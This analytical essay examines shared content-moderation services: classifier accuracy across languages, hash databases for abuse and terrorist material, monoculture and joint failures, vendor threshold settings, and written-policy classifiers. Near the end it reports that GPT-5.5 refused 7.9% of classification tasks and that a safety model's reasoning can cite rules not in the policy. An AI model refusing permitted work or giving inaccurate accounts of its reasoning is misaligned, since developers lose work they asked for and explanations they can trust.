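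The largest gains also show how bad the old service had been. The score for Telugu, a language of southern India, rose 6.4-fold on a scale that ends at 1, so the old score was at most 0.16. Until 2024, developers with Telugu-speaking users were relying on a classifier that hardly worked for them. OpenAI's 2026 developer document gives no newer figures for languages.

### Better than what, and for whom

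The argument has to show that shared services work better than what developers would otherwise use, both on average and for the groups most affected by errors. An average can improve while some people end up worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a word list wrongly removes 5% of everyone's acceptable posts, while a hosted service wrongly removes 3% for most members but 12% for the one in twenty who writes in a dialect. If everyone posts equally often, the hosted service lowers the overall rate from 5% to about 3.5%, but dialect speakers lose more than twice as many acceptable posts as they did under the word list.

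The best evidence on real posts comes from the random tweets that Tonneau and colleagues labelled. They compared Perspective's score for attacks on identity with freely available hate speech classifiers. The table gives average precision, in per cent, for Perspective and the best of those classifiers.

| Tweets | Perspective | Best open classifier |
|---|---|---|
| French | 37.7 | 16.0 |
| Spanish | 34.1 | 11.6 |
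| German | 18.8 | 19.3 |
| Portuguese | 14.5 | 3.1 |
| Indonesian | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| Arabic | 10.2 | 5.8 |
| English | 10.1 | 9.0 |
| India, in English | 42.9 | 7.8 |
| United States | 12.3 | 9.8 |
| Kenya | 9.1 | None available |
| Nigeria | 8.6 | 30.9 |

Perspective usually beat the academic classifiers, often by a wide margin, although its scores were poor in absolute terms. Earlier studies on academic datasets had found the reverse. Tonneau and colleagues think Perspective did better here because Jigsaw had optimised it for real comments, while the academic models were trained on research datasets. In *HateCheckHIn* (2022), an earlier test on Hindi, Perspective also beat two other models. The scale of Jigsaw's effort may be part of the explanation. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw trained Perspective on 38 million records and offered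 it free in 18 languages.

Small general-purpose language models did worse than Perspective nearly everywhere in the comparison. But those were 2024 models with 8 billion parameters, so developers can't infer much from the result about the models available now.

Results from Nigeria complicate the case for shared services. A classifier built for Nigerian tweets scored more than three times as high as Perspective. The size of that gap is uncertain, because the sample contained only about 60 hateful tweets and the labelling guidelines drew partly on the definition used to train the Nigerian model. Still, the result fits a pattern across the twelve languages and countries. Detection worked better where research datasets covered the groups that people actually attack (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of labelled data made no statistically significant difference. If this holds more widely,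 a local team that knows which groups are attacked and in what words can outperform a vendor with far more data.

Perspective's scores also varied. They were low for Arabic and Indonesian, but the open classifiers did even worse, and Kenya had no open classifier to compare. Speakers of poorly served languages can therefore have good reason to complain about a shared service even if they are better off with it.

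The evidence is thinner for groups that are often targets of hate. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues also cite studies in which Perspective labelled replies to hate speech as hateful and over-moderated reclaimed slurs. OpenAI's classifier had a similar bias, which the template sentences did not fully remove. A word list can't recognise a reclaimed slur either, but it would flag "I am a gay man" only if someone had listed "gay". Neither Markov and colleagues nor Tonneau and colleagues tested a word list, so the comparison the argument depends on is missing for these groups.

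### Fingerprints of known material

Pooling makes most sense when the task is to recognise a picture or video that a person has already judged. For example, after a trained reviewer confirms that an image shows child sexual abuse, software turns the image into a hash, a string of data that identifies it, and an organisation adds the hash to a shared list. A site then computes the hash of each upload and checks it against the list. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so moderation systems generally use perceptual hashes, which record features such as shapes and corners and still match if the picture is resized or rotated. Gorwa and colleagues expect fewer wrong removals from matching than from prediction, because matching looks for examples that people have already checked.

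No forum could build such a list itself without collecting illegal images. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) does that work for the industry. In an account published by Google, NCMEC says it offers companies more than five million hashes of triple-vetted material. Its British counterpart, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), had people assess 514,831 images and videos in 2025, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*.

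The quality of this work is unusually well documented. In 2023, nine moderators from Concentrix (2024), an outsourcing company, checked all 538,922 images and videos on NCMEC's own list twice against the definition in US law. They found 59 exceptions, or about one in 9,100. Fifty did not meet the definition, five were cartoons or anime, two were damaged files, and in two the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child. NCMEC removed all 59 within five business days. The audit did not cover how often the software matches an innocent picture to an entry on the list, but a small developer is very unlikely to come close to that standard alone.

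One wrong entry on a shared blocklist can still do a lot of damage. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation listed the cover of an album by the rock band Scorpions. British internet providers blocked the band's Wikipedia entry, and most British users lost the ability to edit any page on Wikipedia.

### The dispute over terrorist material

Terrorist material is harder to pool because people disagree about what belongs on the list. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) pointed out in an early objection that no context makes it lawful to publish child abuse images. But journalists, researchers and opponents of extremism all have legitimate reasons to share terrorist footage.

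The main database belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft founded in 2017. At the end of 2024, GIFCT had 33 member platforms and about 2.3 million hashes, covering some 408,000 distinct items (GIFCT, 2025). Seven more platforms, including TikTok, Roblox and Anthropic, joined the following year (GIFCT, *Our Impact in 2025*, 2026).

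The system's best-known test came in March 2019, when a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Facebook added hashes for about 800 versions of the video to the database. In the first 24 hours, it automatically blocked about 1.2 million of at least 1.5 million attempts to upload the video to Facebook. Tech Policy Press' *Platform convergence and the limits of technical solutions to counter online hate* calls the industry's coordinated response to such attacks a marked improvement on the late 2010s.

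Gorwa and colleagues nevertheless describe the database as secretive, and Douek treats it as a prime example of a "content cartel", in which platforms work together to remove content or people without adequate oversight. In 2020, only members knew what the database contained or who had added each item, and outsiders had no established way to audit it or challenge an entry. If one platform wrongly classed footage of a war crime as propaganda, the other members would be more likely to remove it too, and the person who posted it might never learn where the mistake began. A central list also gives governments, especially those that call their opponents terrorists, a convenient target for pressure.

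GIFCT replies that a shared hash does not trigger any action by itself. Each member decides under its own rules how to use the database and what to do about a match. GIFCT has also published its criteria for inclusion, and members can record whether they agree with an entry.

In practice these safeguards look weak. At the end of 2024 only about 2% of the hashes had any feedback, though nearly all of it was agreement. Among hashes labelled by type of behaviour, about three quarters were labelled as glorifying terrorist acts and only 2% as imminent threats. Deciding what counts as glorification takes the sort of fine legal judgement that David Kaye, then the UN's expert on free expression, worried about leaving to companies. A member's right to decide for itself also doesn't guarantee that anyone reviews the content. Facebook said in 2016 that it would not remove matches automatically, but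 after the Christchurch attack it did so on a huge scale.

The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* points out that small platforms are the least able to check what they receive, and that Muslims, LGBTQ+ people and speakers of minority languages are among those most likely to suffer from wrongful removals. Many of the people consulted for an assessment that GIFCT itself published saw a disproportionate focus on Islamist over white supremacist content. GIFCT has since widened its criteria beyond groups on a UN sanctions list to include attackers' manifestos and certain types of behaviour. Even a skewed database, though, was better for Arabic speakers on JustPaste.it than a ban on their language.

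The smallest sites may not be able to join shared services directly. GIFCT requires its members to publish regular transparency reports, handle user appeals and publicly commit to human rights, which would be difficult for a site run by a cycling club, for example. Such sites depend on larger companies to pass on the benefits, as the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare did when it gave all its customers a free tool for finding child abuse images.

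An outside audit like NCMEC's would address much of the criticism, but it would be harder to carry out because GIFCT stores only hashes. Auditors would have to ask each member for the original images and videos, which members delete when their retention periods expire.

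## The case that shared services spread one judgement and its errors

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), a paper on equal opportunity, points out that the cost of building a classifier also encourages monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same system or on systems built from the same parts. Critics worry that many forums that might have judged a post differently from one another now judge it the same way.

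### One definition of harm, or the same mistakes

That worry combines two claims, either of which can be true without the other: that applications converge on a single definition of harm, and that they make the same mistakes.

Suppose three history-teaching applications keep Microsoft's default filter, and the classifier follows Microsoft's written rules perfectly. All three block a neutral account of genocide because they share Microsoft's definition of harm, which places the account at medium severity. Now suppose three forums write different policies but train their own classifiers on the same public collection of hateful posts. If that collection lacks the coded insults that people use against a local minority, all three forums may miss them.

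Convergence can be good, since hardly anyone wants forums to set their own definitions of child sexual abuse. It becomes a problem when communities have good reasons to differ, as a bereavement forum and a children's game do about the word "suicide". How far applications converge depends on how many keep the vendors' settings. Testing whether the services make the same mistakes requires sending the same posts to several of them.

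What counts as a mistake also depends on whose definition is used. A teacher would say the filter was wrong to block a question about Treblinka, even if it applied Microsoft's rules correctly. By the teacher's standard, applications that rely on Microsoft's definition will make the same mistakes, however accurate the classifier is.

### How a more accurate tool can leave everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared tool can do harm even if it is more accurate than what each user had before. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates, whose true values the firms can't see. A firm can rank the candidates by its own judgement, independently of the other firm, or use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for both firms. The firms hire in random order, and each takes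 the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

In an invented example, three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0. A firm's own judgement ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the tool does so 59% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person each firm hires, calculated with the Mallows model, one of the ranking models in the paper. In this model, the more pairs of candidates a ranking puts in the wrong order, the less likely that ranking is.

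| Firms using the tool | Result for a firm with the tool | Result for a firm using its own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 62.1 |
| One | 63.6 | 61.5 |
| Both | 61.7 | – |

A firm does better with the tool whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. They end up with 61.7 each, less than the 62.1 they had without it.

The firm that hires second loses out. If it shares a list with its rival, it gets the second name on that list, along with any error in the ranking. With its own list, it gets a fresh opinion. When the two lists agree on the best candidate, the fresh opinion adds nothing on average. When they disagree, the firm gets its own first choice instead of a second choice. For two equally accurate rankings, the gain from independence is therefore

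how often the first choices differ × the average gap in value between first and second choice when they differ.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem has two conditions. This gain must be positive, and the firm that hires second must do better when its rival is less accurate. They prove the theorem by gradually making the tool more accurate. A firm whose rival uses the tool prefers its own judgement when the tool is only as accurate as that judgement, but prefers the tool when it is nearly perfect. At some accuracy in between, the firm has no preference. Both firms would then do better if neither used the tool, because each would face a less accurate rival that leaves better candidates behind. If the tool is very slightly more accurate than that, both firms strictly prefer to use it, even though they would still do better if neither did.

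The loss is often small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three candidates, it is about 4% of the firms' combined result. In another, with three firms, each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under one standard ranking model, sharing makes no difference, and under another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own. But Kleinberg and Raghavan also found that the tool can turn a positive total into a negative one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

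The result doesn't carry over directly to moderation, because only one firm can hire a given candidate, while any number of forums can accept the same post. If only the total number of mistakes matters, a tool that makes fewer mistakes on each forum also makes fewer in total, however many forums share it.

Other parts of the model do apply to moderation services. Customers who send the same text to the same classifier can expect the same score, and each developer chooses a service without considering what happens to people whom other sites have already turned away. Sharing a classifier then does harm when several mistakes together are worse than the sum of their separate effects. Being shut out of every bereavement forum, for example, may leave someone with nobody to talk to, on top of the upset of losing each one. Attackers can also exploit sharing, because a misspelling that gets a threat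 past one forum's filter gets it past every forum with the same filter and threshold.

### Counting joint failures

A joint failure happens when every application wrongly judges the same item or person. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure it with a ratio:

share of cases that every application gets wrong ÷ share expected if their failures were independent.

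The expected share is the product of the applications' failure rates. A ratio of 1 means that joint failures are as common as they would be by chance, and a higher ratio means that they are more common.

Suppose three applications receive the same 1,000 harmful posts. If each has its own filter, and each filter independently misses 30% of the posts, all three would be expected to miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of them. The table compares this with a shared filter that misses 20%.

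| | Three independent filters | One shared filter |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that no application misses | 343 | 800 |
| Posts that one application misses | 441 | 0 |
| Posts that two applications miss | 189 | 0 |
| Posts that all three miss | 27 | 200 |
| Total misses | 900 | 600 |

The shared filter makes a third fewer mistakes, missing 20% of posts instead of 30%, but the chance that a post is missed everywhere rises from 2.7% to 20%. Three independent filters that each missed 20% of posts would all miss the same one only 0.8% of the time. The ratio of actual joint failures to the number expected from independent filters therefore rises from 1 to 25.

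Whether that is a change for the worse depends on the kind of harm. If someone posts the same attack threat to all three sites, only one site needs to notice it to call the police. Independent filters are better for this, because at least one of them catches 973 of the 1,000 posts, while the shared filter catches 800. But if the post contains instructions for making a bomb, a single surviving copy can do damage. The shared filter is then much better, because it removes 800 posts from all three sites, while the independent filters remove only 343 from all three.

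A wrongful block usually matters most when every site blocks the same person, because someone whom even one site accepts still has somewhere to go. Suppose 10,000 people join the same three forums, and each forum's own filter wrongly blocks 10% of them independently. About 2,710 people are blocked on at least one forum, but only ten are blocked on all three. If the forums instead share a filter that wrongly blocks 5%, the number of wrongful blocks drops from 3,000 to 1,500, but the same 500 people are blocked on every forum. Far fewer people are blocked at all, but 500 rather than ten have no alternative among the three.

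The ratio can mislead on its own. If the shared filter's miss rate falls from 20% to 10%, joint failures halve, yet the ratio rises from 25 to 100. Bommasani and colleagues separated the measure from accuracy so that a good average couldn't hide the people whom every system fails. Working out how many such people there are also requires the share of cases that every application gets wrong.

Sites that share a classifier are less likely to all make the same error if they set different thresholds, but the benefit is limited. Because every site receives the same scores, all of them miss any harmful post that the strictest site misses, and all of them wrongly block any user whom the most lenient site wrongly blocks.

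### Sharing data and sharing models

In the same 2022 paper, Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems that share parts are more likely to fail the same people. They used datasets common in research on algorithmic fairness, including 1,000 German credit contracts and US census survey data on 3.6 million people. On each dataset, they trained several models for different tasks, such as predicting whether someone has a job or health insurance. In one version of the experiment, all the models learned from the same people's records, and in the other, each model learned from different people, drawn at random from the same dataset. They tried four types of model and averaged 25 runs for each setting.

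Models trained on the same records were generally more likely to fail the same people than models trained on different records, though some comparisons showed no difference or the reverse. Error rates were almost identical in both cases, so a developer who checked only accuracy wouldn't have noticed the shared failures. The effect was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so a fairness audit comparing groups could miss it too.

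The results for shared base models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to their own tasks, were mixed. For images, the team built classifiers to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. The classifiers failed on the same photographs more often when they were trained from scratch than when they were adapted from a shared base model, the opposite of what the team had expected. The team suspects that training from scratch taught the classifiers quirks of the celebrity photographs, while the base model's much broader training protected against this.

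For text, the team adapted one base model to four tasks, including hate speech detection. Failures overlapped most when the team kept the base model fixed and trained only a final layer. Retraining the whole model reduced the overlap, but a method that left 99.92% of the base model unchanged gave about the same result, so the amount of sharing didn't predict overlap well. The text experiments had no version without a shared base model, and because each task used different texts, the team could compare failures only at the level of gender groups.

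Two moderation vendors that start from the same language model may therefore make different mistakes, depending on how they adapt it. The results on training data give more reason to worry that vendors will share mistakes if they learn from the same labelled posts, but those results come from credit and census records, which are very different from forum comments.

### Four million job applications

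Researchers rarely see how several companies' systems assess the same person. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained such records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants using online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants play 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics doesn't recommend those who score below 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications score below 0.5, and employers are very likely to reject them without human review.

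Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every application had an independent 41.8% chance of failing, those shares would be roughly 3% and 0.02%. The study uses a more careful baseline, based on the rejection rate of each position, and the observed rates were significantly higher than that too. The 10% is based on 35,712 people, but only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% represents about 20 of them.

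Few of these people were assessed by the same model twice, because applicants seldom applied to two employers that shared one, although 42 models served more than one employer. Most of the overlap arose between different models that pymetrics had built in a similar way and that used the same stored game results. Applicants could replay the games only after 330 days. If moderation works similarly, the same users could fail moderation on many sites even if a vendor gave every customer a customised classifier.

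To find out whether people could avoid rejection by applying elsewhere, the researchers obtained scores for 939 randomly chosen applicants from 495 models. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations, so no one was rejected by every model. But people don't apply for every job. When the researchers limited each person to jobs that shared applicants with the jobs that person had already tried, people needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

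The team also reanalysed an experiment in which other researchers had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as they would be if each decision were independent. For example, 28.9% of those who applied to four positions heard back from none of them, compared with an expected 33.3%.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because the fictitious applicants were meant to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability, and some would fail repeatedly even if every employer judged them separately. The pymetrics data include no independent measure of ability, so we can't determine from them how much of the overlap comes from sharing a vendor. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the study's researchers, makes the stronger claim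 that the tools "shut the same people out of jobs everywhere they apply". In an interview, Smith's *Q&A* (2026), co-author Sarah Bana says that the paper contains no causal evidence.

Across all positions in the study, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a gap small enough to pass the test US regulators use to look for discrimination. But when Bommasani, Bana and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and these positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. A moderation vendor's overall accuracy could similarly hide forums where its classifier treats one group badly.

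### When an arbitrary rule applies everywhere

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) trace the most prominent moral objection to monoculture to the philosopher Kathleen Creel and several co-authors. Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman set out an early version in "The Algorithmic Leviathan".

Creel and Hellman start by arguing that an isolated arbitrary decision wrongs nobody. By "arbitrary" they mean one that fails to serve the decision-maker's own aims. An employer who interviews only people wearing purple shoelaces may be running the business badly, but has no general duty to applicants to run it well. Rejecting people because of their race does wrong them, but it does so because it is discriminatory, even if it serves the employer's aims.

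Machine learning easily produces arbitrary rules, because a model learns whatever patterns separate its training examples. One system for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise the word "PORTABLE", which a mobile scanner stamped on its images, because patients scanned that way were more likely to have pneumonia. OpenAI's early moderation classifier similarly treated the # sign as evidence of hate. If one forum deletes harmless posts because they contain hashtags, its members can go elsewhere, and in Creel and Hellman's view the forum hasn't wronged them.

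The moral position changes when many decision-makers use the same rule, because the same people lose one opportunity after another. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale must be justified, and that an arbitrary rule can't justify it. Even a rule that serves the companies' aims may not justify severe exclusion. Breaking up a dominant vendor might not solve the problem, since its competitors may train on the same data and learn the same arbitrary rule.

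Their examples are jobs and loans, and they accept that the concern is less serious in less important areas of life. Someone rejected by every cycling forum has lost a pastime. The argument is stronger for a bereaved person looking for support, or for a trader who can't message customers on any marketplace.

Creel and Hellman propose adding some randomness. Several classifiers can be equally accurate while making mistakes about different people, so a company could keep a set of them and choose one at random for each decision. In moderation, people could exploit this by resubmitting a threat until one of the classifiers allowed it, so a service would have to save its first decision and reuse it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies a related problem, the limits on training predictors that are accurate individually but rarely wrong together.

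### Fair consistency and unavoidable overlap

Hedden and Raghavan (Raghavan also co-wrote the two-firm model) reply that monoculture needn't exclude more people. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people are left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though the choice of algorithms affects who those ten are. They concede that the answer would be different if firms hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, because separate algorithms would then give each candidate more chances. They set that case aside for hiring because it assumes that using more algorithms creates more jobs.

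Moderation, however, does use thresholds. A forum has no fixed number of posts to accept, so accepting one doesn't mean rejecting another. This reply, though strong for hiring, therefore does little to answer the objection to shared moderation.

Another of their points applies better to moderation. Discrimination may be easier to find and correct when every outcome depends on one algorithm than when it emerges from many acting together. If researchers discover that a hosted service flags "I am a gay man", they can report it to one vendor, and a correction can reach every customer. With a thousand home-made filters, someone would have to find and fix the same fault repeatedly. Consistency also helps users, who can learn one set of rules and expect other people to face the same ones. But a shared filter that mistakes a dialect for abuse will treat its speakers unfairly on every site that uses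 it.

Separate filters might not protect those speakers. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2022 that human recruiters with the same prejudices can also turn away the same people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models make overlapping errors, and that the overlap is substantially greater among accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture. Developers who leave a hosted service and build their own filters on leading language models may therefore end up with many of the same mistakes.

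Even unrelated filters would tend to miss the same posts, because some posts are hard for any filter to judge. Suppose half of all harmful posts are blunt and half are veiled, and three independent filters each miss 10% of the blunt posts and 50% of the veiled ones. Each filter misses 30% overall, as in the earlier example. But 6.3% of harmful posts get past all three, instead of 2.7%, so the joint-failure ratio is 2.3.

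Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and those of 451 models to a harder set. Earlier methods had found that the models agreed far more than their accuracy could explain. Much of this excess agreement disappeared once the researchers allowed for some questions being harder than others, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

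The correction can also hide real overlap. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the excess agreement seemed to vanish, because the method treated the questions these models tended to get wrong as simply hard. The agreement reappeared as they added models from other companies. A test of moderation services could go wrong in the same way if it estimated each post's difficulty from the services' own mistakes, because closely related services would then look more independent than they are.

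## The case that developers remain in charge

Vendors say developers don't have to pass on a vendor's judgement unchanged, although the worry about shared errors assumes that they will. The vendors present their defaults as starting points, let customers adjust them, and hold customers responsible for the result.

### What vendors tell their customers

Google Cloud sells a text classifier that scores documents on 16 attributes, from insults and violence to health, politics and religious belief. Its guide to the classifier, *Moderate text*, describes the scores as "only predictions" and warns, "You shouldn't depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy." Google also disclaims responsibility for "interpreting or using these scores for business decisions". Yet it invites customers to choose thresholds "that are right for your business", which is hard to do with scores they shouldn't depend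 on. Still, Google has a good reason to leave the choice to customers, since a church couldn't use a site that blocked every text with a high score for religious belief.

Amazon's terms go further and make customers and their users responsible for "all decisions made, advice given, actions taken, and failures to take action" (AWS, *Responsible AI Policy*, 2025). Under that wording, if a guardrail misses a death threat, the customer is responsible for the failure to act. For decisions that affect someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, the customer must also assess the risks and arrange testing and human oversight. Where Amazon returns scores, the developer decides what to do with them. AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores* states, "You pick the threshold that counts as a violation".

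Developers who loosen Gemini's filters must still comply with Google's Prohibited Use Policy, and Microsoft holds customers responsible for keeping their applications within its code of conduct.

Terms like these establish who is responsible for a mistake, but they don't show that the customer could have prevented it. It's fair to hold a forum responsible for a threshold it could have changed, but harder to blame it for a definition of violence that only Microsoft can edit.

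### How far customers can move the settings

As of June 2026, every Microsoft customer could change the severity thresholds, but turning a filter partly or fully off required approval. Only customers and partners with a Microsoft account team, or in an eligible programme, could apply. For everyone else, the loosest setting blocked content the classifier rated as high severity.

Ordinary customers can replace the settings for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, but they can't delete those four controls. They also can't edit Microsoft's default guardrail, so a developer who wants different thresholds has to create a new guardrail and assign it to the model. Developers can also choose a guardrail for each request, so a forum could use a looser one for its bereavement board than for its main page. This doesn't work for requests containing images, which get the default guardrail.

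In *Azure OpenAI API*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, Bell (2026) describes a startup that handles sensitive material and had set its filters to block only high-severity content. The filter still blocked one prompt after the team had removed everything that anyone might misread. Bell applied for modified filters, but Microsoft refused, giving the reason as "Unmanaged", and said it wasn't accepting applications to become a managed customer. An older Microsoft guide, *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, already told customers that they couldn't become managed "at this time". Bell's is one customer's account, but the refusal fits Microsoft's published rule.

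Other developers have run into the same limit. In February 2026 a user posting as JDA asked how to get approval for a professional application after the violence filter kept reacting to search results. Rewriting the instructions in clinical language had only partly helped.

Developers can also struggle to find out what they control. Rehman (2025), in *Default Content Filters Blocking Legitimate Personal Data in Real-Time GPT Bots*, complained that the default filter was interfering with customers' phone numbers. A Microsoft moderator suggested a custom filter but warned that, without approval, the default might still block some content. The moderator also said that labelling content without blocking it requires approval, although Microsoft's overview of its filters offers that setting to customers generally. Microsoft's configuration guide again confuses strict and loose settings, advising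 developers to "start restrictive" with higher severity thresholds, which are looser.

Google lets customers turn its adjustable filters on and off freely, but some developers may find it harder to see the filters' scores and decide for themselves what to block. The BLOCK_NONE setting makes this possible by returning scores without blocking, and Google's guide for app developers recommends it to anyone who already has a moderation system. However, Google Cloud doesn't offer the setting to all users. The alternative, OFF, is the default for recent models and returns no scores.

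Amazon's guardrails give customers the most freedom. Customers can set each harm category anywhere from no filtering to the strictest level, and AWS mentions no approval step. They can also ban topics and words they choose.

Amazon's limits on developers lie outside the guardrail. AWS checks for child abuse images regardless of the customer's settings, and it can suspend customers who break its rules. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps most customers' traffic for up to 30 days and may have people review what a classifier flags. Guardrail settings don't affect the models' own refusals either. According to AWS, some of the model makers' rules are absolute and others allow exceptions.

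| Vendor | Open to any customer | Needs approval | Closed to every customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Severity thresholds, set separately for prompts and answers | Turning a filter off; changing abuse monitoring | Editing the default guardrail, though customers can replace it |
| Google | Thresholds for adjustable filters, including off | On Google Cloud, BLOCK_NONE for some users | Turning off protections against child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons |
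| Amazon Bedrock | Strength of each harm filter, including none; banned topics and words | Exceptions to some model makers' rules | Turning off checks for child abuse images |

Changing a threshold also doesn't change what a category means. The history teacher can't adjust the threshold on Microsoft's violence filter to separate describing violence from encouraging it.

### Classifiers that read the developer's own policy

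A written-policy classifier judges content against a policy text that the developer supplies, so the developer can change the rules by editing the text. An ordinary classifier is trained on labelled posts without the policy behind the labels, so changing its rules means labelling more posts and retraining the model.

Suppose the bereavement forum writes three rules:

1. Remove messages that urge someone to hurt themselves.
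2. If a writer expresses a wish to die, leave the message up and alert a volunteer.
3. Don't remove a message under rule 1 if the writer is quoting abuse in order to report it.

The forum's software sends these rules to the model along with a post. The model writes out its reasoning and then a verdict, which the software acts on. If the model works as intended, it applies rule 1 to the bully's message, rule 2 to the member's wish to be dead, and rule 3 to a complaint that quotes the bully, which stays up. Developers can't make these distinctions by adjusting the thresholds on Microsoft's four categories.

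Developers often put rules in a numbered list. The prompt in *AdaGuard* (2026), for example, has the model check the text against each numbered policy independently.

Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma give developers some control over the rules. Developers can download both models and edit the descriptions of harm categories that the models read along with the content. But the models learned to apply their makers' categories. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) therefore class both with guardrails built on fixed lists of risks in *SafePyramid*, a test of how well models follow written policies. They consider such models less suited to a customer's own rules.

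OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard to apply whatever policy a developer gives it. The company says that "the developer always decides what policy to use". OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two free, downloadable versions and gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating. The method came from an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. The chief technology officer of ROOST, a partner organisation that works on open safety tools, makes the same case in ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, praising a design in which organisations bring their own "definitions of harm".

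The model gives a verdict but no score, according to *gpt-oss-safeguard*, Mozilla.ai's guide to software that runs it, so the developer has no threshold to adjust and can make the filter stricter only by rewriting the policy. If the software can't find a verdict in the model's answer, it treats the content as a violation. Microsoft's filter, by contrast, lets the request through when it fails.

### How well the models follow a policy

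In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model got 46.3% of test items right and the smaller one 43.6%. The general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%. These figures understate how accurate the models are on a single policy, because OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an item as right only if the model judged it correctly under all of them. If there were ten policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would score 46.3%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so outsiders can't calculate the error rate for a single policy.

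On the public test set from OpenAI's 2022 moderation research, both versions had an F1 score of 82.9%. F1 combines precision and recall into one figure that is high only when both are high. On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, they scored 79.3% and 79.9%. The smaller model did about as well as the larger one on both sets.

Zhang and colleagues tested harder policies. They used language models to write 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, and three policies for each. The simplest policies contained about 16 independent rules. The next level added exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in all. The hardest expressed similar rules in invented terms, so that a model couldn't fall back on prior notions of harm. A model scored a point only if it identified exactly the rules that the conversation broke, typically five to seven.

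The table gives the percentage of conversations for which the model identified exactly the right rules. In half the tests, it read the whole policy at once. In the other half, it judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already sorted for it.

| Policy | GPT-5.5, whole policy | GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
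|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 54.0 | 47.8 | 38.6 | 46.5 |
| With exceptions and conditions | 35.3 | 51.5 | 2.0 | 42.3 |
| Invented terminology | 12.9 | 12.1 | 0.2 | 8.0 |

OpenAI's safety model failed almost completely at handling exceptions when it had to read the whole policy at once. Rule 3 of the bereavement forum's policy is such an exception, although three rules are much easier to keep track of than 29. Checking the rules separately helped a lot, but it takes about 29 model calls per conversation, and someone has to work out beforehand which exceptions belong to which rule.

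Exact matching is a strict standard here too. With independent rules, the safety model's labels differed from the answer key on only 18% of the rules marked as broken by either one. The key itself is imperfect, because language models wrote its labels and human experts checked only a sample, though they agreed with more than 90% of the labels in it. Newer general-purpose models may also do better than GPT-5.5.

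The kinds of mistake matter as much as the totals. Models often reacted to a keyword without checking who was speaking or whether the speaker rejected the idea, so GPT-5.5 could treat a chatbot that mentioned a prohibited view as endorsing it. A history lesson could be misjudged in the same way. GPT-5.5 also refused to answer in 7.9% of cases. Zhang and colleagues left these refusals out of the scores, but a forum would still have to decide what to do with the post.

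Three smaller classifiers that apply a written policy matched the answer key in only 26.7%, 6.5% and 0.0% of conversations, even when they judged one independent rule at a time.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. It also warns that the model's written reasoning can include invented material, such as rules that aren't in the policy. Reading the reasoning helps a developer find mistakes, but a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the model applied the policy.

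### What it costs

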